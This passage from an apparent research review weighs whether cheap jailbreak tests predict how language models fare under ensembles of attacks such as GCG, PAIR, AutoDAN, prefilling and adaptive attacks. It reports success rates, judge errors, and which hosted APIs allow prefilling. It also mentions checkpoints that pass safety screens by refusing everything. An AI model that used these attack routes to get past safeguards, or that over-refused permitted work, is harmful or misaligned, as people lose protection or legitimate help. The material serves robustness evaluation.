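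Which model is more robust can even depend on how long the same attack runs. Under PAIR, the original Qwen model was more robust than the safety-trained version at low computing budgets but less robust at higher ones. Model size also matters more for some attacks than for others. GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 73% on the 7-billion-parameter version, while the templates' success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

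The undefended models in Coalson and Hong's experiments provide a small independent check on direct prompting. The last column gives the average over six attacks, three of which are not shown.

| Model | Direct prompting | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 58.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
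| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 59.5% | 89.5% | 31.0% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 40.0% | 81.0% | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 46.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

Direct prompting does not predict average ASR under attack here. Llama 3 8B shares the highest direct ASR but has the lowest average under attack. However, the direct scores range only from 1.0% to 2.5%, or two to five answers out of 200 requests, so they are mostly noise. Five models are also too few to contradict the Munich correlations, and an average over attacks measures something different from an ensemble, which needs only one attack to succeed. The models' ranking also depends on the attack. Llama 2 7B does worse than Gemma 2 9B under GCG but far better under AutoDAN.

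Coalson and Hong then built a defence against the weakness they had found. Their training repeatedly finds a refusal direction, removes it, and makes the model learn to refuse without it, so that an attack can't disable refusal by suppressing one signal. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of the six attacks fell to 0.5%. But when the testers prefilled the start of the answer, the defended model still produced harmful answers to 83.5% to 87.5% of requests, depending on the length of the prefilled text. The same training kept the success rate of prefilling at or below 5.5% for both Gemma models and for Qwen2.5 14B. The defended Llama model therefore needs both tests, because direct prompting (0%) gives a good idea of the danger from someone who can only write prompts, and prefilling of the danger from someone who controls the start of the answer.

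Similar reversals occur among larger commercial models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. This range is compatible with the premise, because some attacks are stronger than others, but the order of the models also changed with the type of attack, which is not. Attacks that generate many prompts and keep the best succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.1 (51%) than on GPT-4 (45%). Attacks that revise a prompt based on the target's answers succeeded far less often on GPT-5.1 (27%) than on GPT-4 (72%). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average success rate of the ten (9%), but one attack succeeded against it 82% of the time.

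Resistance can also change while the weights stay the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven models with three attacks, changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In one case, an ordinary system prompt unrelated to safety raised the ASR of the same attack from 2% to 58%. The model's position along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether a jailbreak would work, which fits the idea of a single dimension, but the system prompt changed that position. Helm and colleagues found a comparable spread when they tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, with ASRs from 22% to 80%. Their combined method could still identify the most susceptible quarter of these configurations fairly well from 50 probes (an area of 0.86). A fast test can therefore detect such differences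 if testers run it with the deployed system prompt.

### Attackers who adapt

GCG, PAIR and the other search attacks adapt their prompts to the target model, but they use the same procedure whatever defence the model has. A determined attacker would study the defence and change the procedure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Attacker Moves Second* for 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over a model. They adapted general search methods to each defence and ran them with large computing budgets. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

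One of the 12 was circuit breakers. All three quick tests would have classed Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 as robust, because each succeeded on fewer than 10% of requests. But Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on requests from the same benchmark, using a second language model that proposed prompts and learned from the results. The Munich sample contains two published circuit-breaker models, but its ensemble contains no attack of this kind.

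If adaptive attackers succeed almost every time against every defended model, their success rates can't be used to rank the models. The ensemble's results would then be a poor guide to adaptive attacks, and so would a proxy that predicted those results perfectly. Models might differ mainly in how much effort it takes to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure this effort as the computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. For PAIR, safety training raised it by about 40% on Qwen3-4B. They did not test adaptive attacks, so their work doesn't show whether a fast proxy could predict the effort those attacks require.

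Beyer and colleagues make a narrower claim than the one this objection addresses, though they sometimes word it more broadly, calling the ensemble a "synthetic red-teamer" and describing it as a simulation of real-world attacks. But they ran the six attacks with recommended settings, and they acknowledge in their introduction that reliable testing takes considerable manual work to fit an attack to a particular model. They also say that others should check whether the results extend to different attack algorithms and model sizes, and they expect direct prompting to need more requests as models become more robust. The results of Nasr and colleagues are compatible with the correlations Beyer and colleagues measured, because those correlations concern a fixed set of general-purpose attacks. The Nasr results do show, however, that a low ensemble ASR, whether measured or predicted, is not evidence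 that a defended model would withstand someone who had studied its defence.

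## Using a cheap test in safety evaluation

The accuracy a proxy needs depends on the decision it will inform. A developer choosing among checkpoints only needs the proxy to rank the most robust ones near the top. Someone publishing a ranking of released models needs the whole order to be right, even when the models were trained differently. Declaring a model safe enough requires an upper limit on how often attackers will succeed, and a low success rate for a weak attack doesn't provide one.

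### Screening ten checkpoints

Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints from one training run and wants to find the most robust one. The developer sends the same 300 harmful requests to all ten, keeps the two with the lowest direct ASR, and runs the full ensemble on those two. The table compares this plan with some alternatives, using the times per request that Beyer and colleagues measured.

| Plan | Time on one processor |
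|---|---|
| Ensemble on all ten | about 1,440 hours (60 days) |
| Direct prompting on all ten, ensemble on two | about 289 hours (12 days) |
| All three proxies on all ten, ensemble on two | about 294 hours (12 days) |
| Direct prompting on all ten, ensemble on three | about 434 hours (18 days) |

Screening saves 80% of the time, and the two ensemble runs take up nearly all of what remains, so the developer has time to screen thoroughly. Running all three proxies adds only five hours. The developer could then use one ensemble run on the checkpoint that best resists direct prompting and the other on the one that best resists the embedding attack.

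The screen also needs harmless requests, because a checkpoint that refuses everything would otherwise score best. In the conference version of their position paper, *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should always measure safety and excessive refusal together. They note that measuring excessive refusal takes little compute, since it requires one answer per request.

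If direct prompting makes errors at the same rate as it did across model families, it will misorder about four of the 45 pairs that ten checkpoints form. If those errors are spread evenly, fewer than one checkpoint on average will be wrongly ranked above the best one, so the best one would usually reach the final two. But neighbouring checkpoints are harder to tell apart than models from different families, and several may tie at or near zero. The ensemble runs can show that a finalist was ranked too high, but they can't recover a good checkpoint that the screen eliminated.

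### When training targets the proxy

A proxy becomes less trustworthy once training has optimised for it. Continuous adversarial training optimises against embedding attacks, and refusal training pushes direct ASR towards zero because the model is trained on plain harmful requests. Either way, the proxy can improve without a matching gain in robustness to the ensemble. This is an inference from how the methods work, and the Munich group's three adversarially trained checkpoints are too few to test it.

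Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues report that the robustness a model gains from R2D2's training against GCG carries over fairly well to AutoDAN, another text attack that tries to elicit the same opening sentences. They also report that the model remains susceptible to PAIR, which relies much less on those sentences, and that a model looks more robust when the test requests and target sentences resemble its training data.

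The proxy could mislead an evaluator even if it agrees with the ensemble. Prefilling, the embedding attack and several attacks in the ensemble all use the dataset's affirmative sentences, nearly all of which follow one template. A model that had learned to avoid that template might do well against all of these attacks. The correlation between the proxy and ensemble scores would then stay high, even though both overstated the model's robustness.

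Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can make that score misleading, even when training hasn't targeted it. Suppose ten checkpoints would each comply with 2% of plain requests, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 300. The checkpoints are equally robust, but there is an 80% chance that the lowest measured rate will be 1% or less. The developer should therefore run the ensemble on requests that weren't used in the screening. Keeping at least one proxy out of the training process altogether would also help.

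### Ranking released models

Released models vary more than checkpoints do, so they are easier to rank coarsely. But readers of a published ranking may also compare neighbouring models, which direct prompting often can't separate. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models on five kinds of prompt, including plain requests, with 50 prompts of each kind. Four models answered none of the plain requests, and their overall rates of harmful answers ranged from 17% to 26%. The other three had rates of 29% to 62%. Direct prompting thus identified the three weaker models but couldn't rank the four stronger ones.

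A ranking based on direct prompting would be less misleading if it put such models in one tier. An evaluator who needs a finer ranking could use more requests or run the ensemble on the tied models, just as the checkpoint developer runs it on the finalists.

### Declaring a model safe enough

Direct prompting is useful mainly for showing that a model fails, because it gives only a lower bound on an attacker's success. If a developer will accept harmful answers to at most 10% of requests under attack, a model that answers 15% of harmful requests when asked directly has already failed, and the ensemble run is unnecessary. A model that answers only 1% could still exceed the limit under attack.

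Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, show how large the gap can be. They tested 23 prefilling strategies, with five versions of each, on a broad set of recent open models, using 179 clearly harmful requests. They also sent each request unaltered 115 times, to match the number of prefilled attempts. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that refused most often without prefilling, but the best single strategy succeeded against it on more than 90% of requests. With all the strategies available, success approached 100% for nearly every large model.

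Evaluators of an open model should measure prefilling as a threat in its own right, whatever it predicts about other attacks. They also need to test more than one opening sentence. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, resisted prefilling better than most models, with an attack success rate of 75% across all strategies. But Struppek and colleagues found that openings tailored to a particular reasoning model worked better than generic ones. The Munich proxy used a single generic opening per request, so it could make such a model look safer than it is.

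### The judge behind both scores

Every attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge, and changing the judge can reorder the models. Niloy and Rahaman first used a rule that counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. Under this rule, Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable of their seven models, with an ASR of 41%. When a language model judged the same answers, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 18% and was the second most robust. This was partly because the rule recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of this model's refusals as successes. The second judge has not been checked against human labels either, and it sets a low bar for success because it counts partial compliance as harmful.

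Language-model judges can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that they did little better than chance in an audit covering three changes that an attack evaluation brings: unusual prompts distort the answers, each target model writes differently, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the accuracy of the HarmBench classifier from the proxy study on answers to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model.

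A good reply to this is that the sample contained only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The paper says 1,437 answers (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless, but the percentages appear to be swapped. If so, nearly four in five of the flagged answers were harmless. The audit therefore tested judges where they are most likely to fail. By contrast, if 90 of 100 answers were obvious refusals, a judge could get all of those right, guess on the other ten, and still be right about 95% of the time.

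That reply works better for direct prompting than for the ensemble, which has 727 answers per request. For a model that never gives a harmful answer and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of its answers, the table shows the share of requests that would wrongly count as jailbroken. It also shows how much a second judge with the same error rate would help if both had to agree.

| Judging | After one answer | After 727 answers |
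|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1% | 99.9% |
| Two judges, the second repeating half of the first's mistakes | 0.5% | 97% |
| Two judges, the second repeating a tenth of them | 0.1% | 52% |
| Two judges with unrelated mistakes | 0.01% | 7% |

The calculation treats mistakes on different answers as independent. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower the figures in the last column. A second judge helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and in the audit the judges often did. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The two-judge rule that Beyer and colleagues used removes some false positives, but determining how many would require human labels from that experiment.

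Judges can also favour particular models. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with StrongREJECT on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 24% between models, although all four models were derived from Mistral 7B. They cite earlier evidence that judges wrongly flag circuit-breaker models more often than ordinary ones. Such a bias could make a well-defended model look weak on the ensemble, where false positives accumulate, while barely changing its direct score.

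Checking flagged answers by hand is practical for the cheap test. At a direct ASR of 5%, a judge flags 15 of 300 answers, so one person could read every flagged answer from ten checkpoints in an afternoon. For the ensemble, the audit suggests collecting several flagged answers per request before counting that request as jailbroken. Neither step finds harmful answers that the judge missed.

### Making results comparable

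Small differences in software also change the ASR. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable configurations, varying the chat template, the filter for unusable tokens and the numerical precision of the weights. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. The 14-point range is almost as wide as the statistical uncertainty from a test of 150 requests. A proxy score from one configuration may therefore be a poor predictor of an ensemble score from another.

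The position paper proposes that each new dataset come with a small, fixed development split for quick experiments, while headline claims would still require the full set. It acknowledges the danger that reviewers will start to accept results from the small split as sufficient. An evaluator can combine a development split, which reduces the number of requests, with a proxy, which reduces the work per request. Running the ensemble on 50 requests takes about 24 hours per model. The developer with ten checkpoints could screen them by direct prompting, run this shorter ensemble test on the best four in four days, and save the full test for the finalists.

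*AdversariaLLM*, the Munich group's toolbox, makes it easier to keep the configuration constant. It includes all six attacks from the ensemble, direct prompting and an embedding-space attack, but it does not list prefilling. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, supplies 13 judges. The toolbox also corrects an error that particularly affects fast tests. Direct prompting is fast largely because it processes many requests in one batch, but standard software can produce different answers in a batch than it does one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, batched answers matched the one-at-a-time answers in 19% of cases with the usual method and 71% with the toolbox. Most of the differences may be harmless changes of wording, but when a model's direct score depends on three or four answers, a few changed verdicts can alter its rank.

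Sampling several answers per request would make the score depend less on any single answer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37% and made the attacks up to a hundred times more efficient. With direct prompting, sampling ten answers per request would take at most 50 minutes per model. The evaluator could then report the average share of harmful answers, which separates models that would tie at zero on one answer. False positives don't accumulate in this average as they do in a count of requests with at least one answer judged harmful. The proxy study used only single greedy answers, so whether this average predicts the ensemble better is still untested.

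### What hosted models allow

An outside tester can't run embedding-space attacks on a closed model, and can use prefilling only where the provider allows it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that these models also reject prefilling. Other providers still offer it in 2026. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* has a trial option that makes an answer begin with text from the developer. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* recommends a similar feature for keeping answers in one language and even for resisting jailbreaks, but notes that it can also make a model answer where it would normally refuse. Huawei Cloud documents prefilling for open models that it hosts. The *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide* from the software company MemberJunction adds Groq and, for some models, OpenRouter, but it is partly out of date because it still lists Anthropic.

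Direct prompting can in principle be used on any model, but on a hosted model it may not be the same test that the Munich group ran. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, which a tester would normally use to get greedy answers, and DeepSeek ignores that setting when its models reason before answering. Testers then need to sample repeatedly. Claude Fable 5.2 also runs behind safety classifiers that can decline a request, so the score measures the model and its filters together. If the filters catch plain requests more reliably than disguised ones, they will lower direct ASR and make it a poor guide to the ensemble's results.

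Testers may also lose access to a model partway through testing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left closed models out of its audit partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions, and partly because providers change or withdraw models without notice. An outside evaluator would need the provider's permission and a fixed model version to repeat even a five-minute test.
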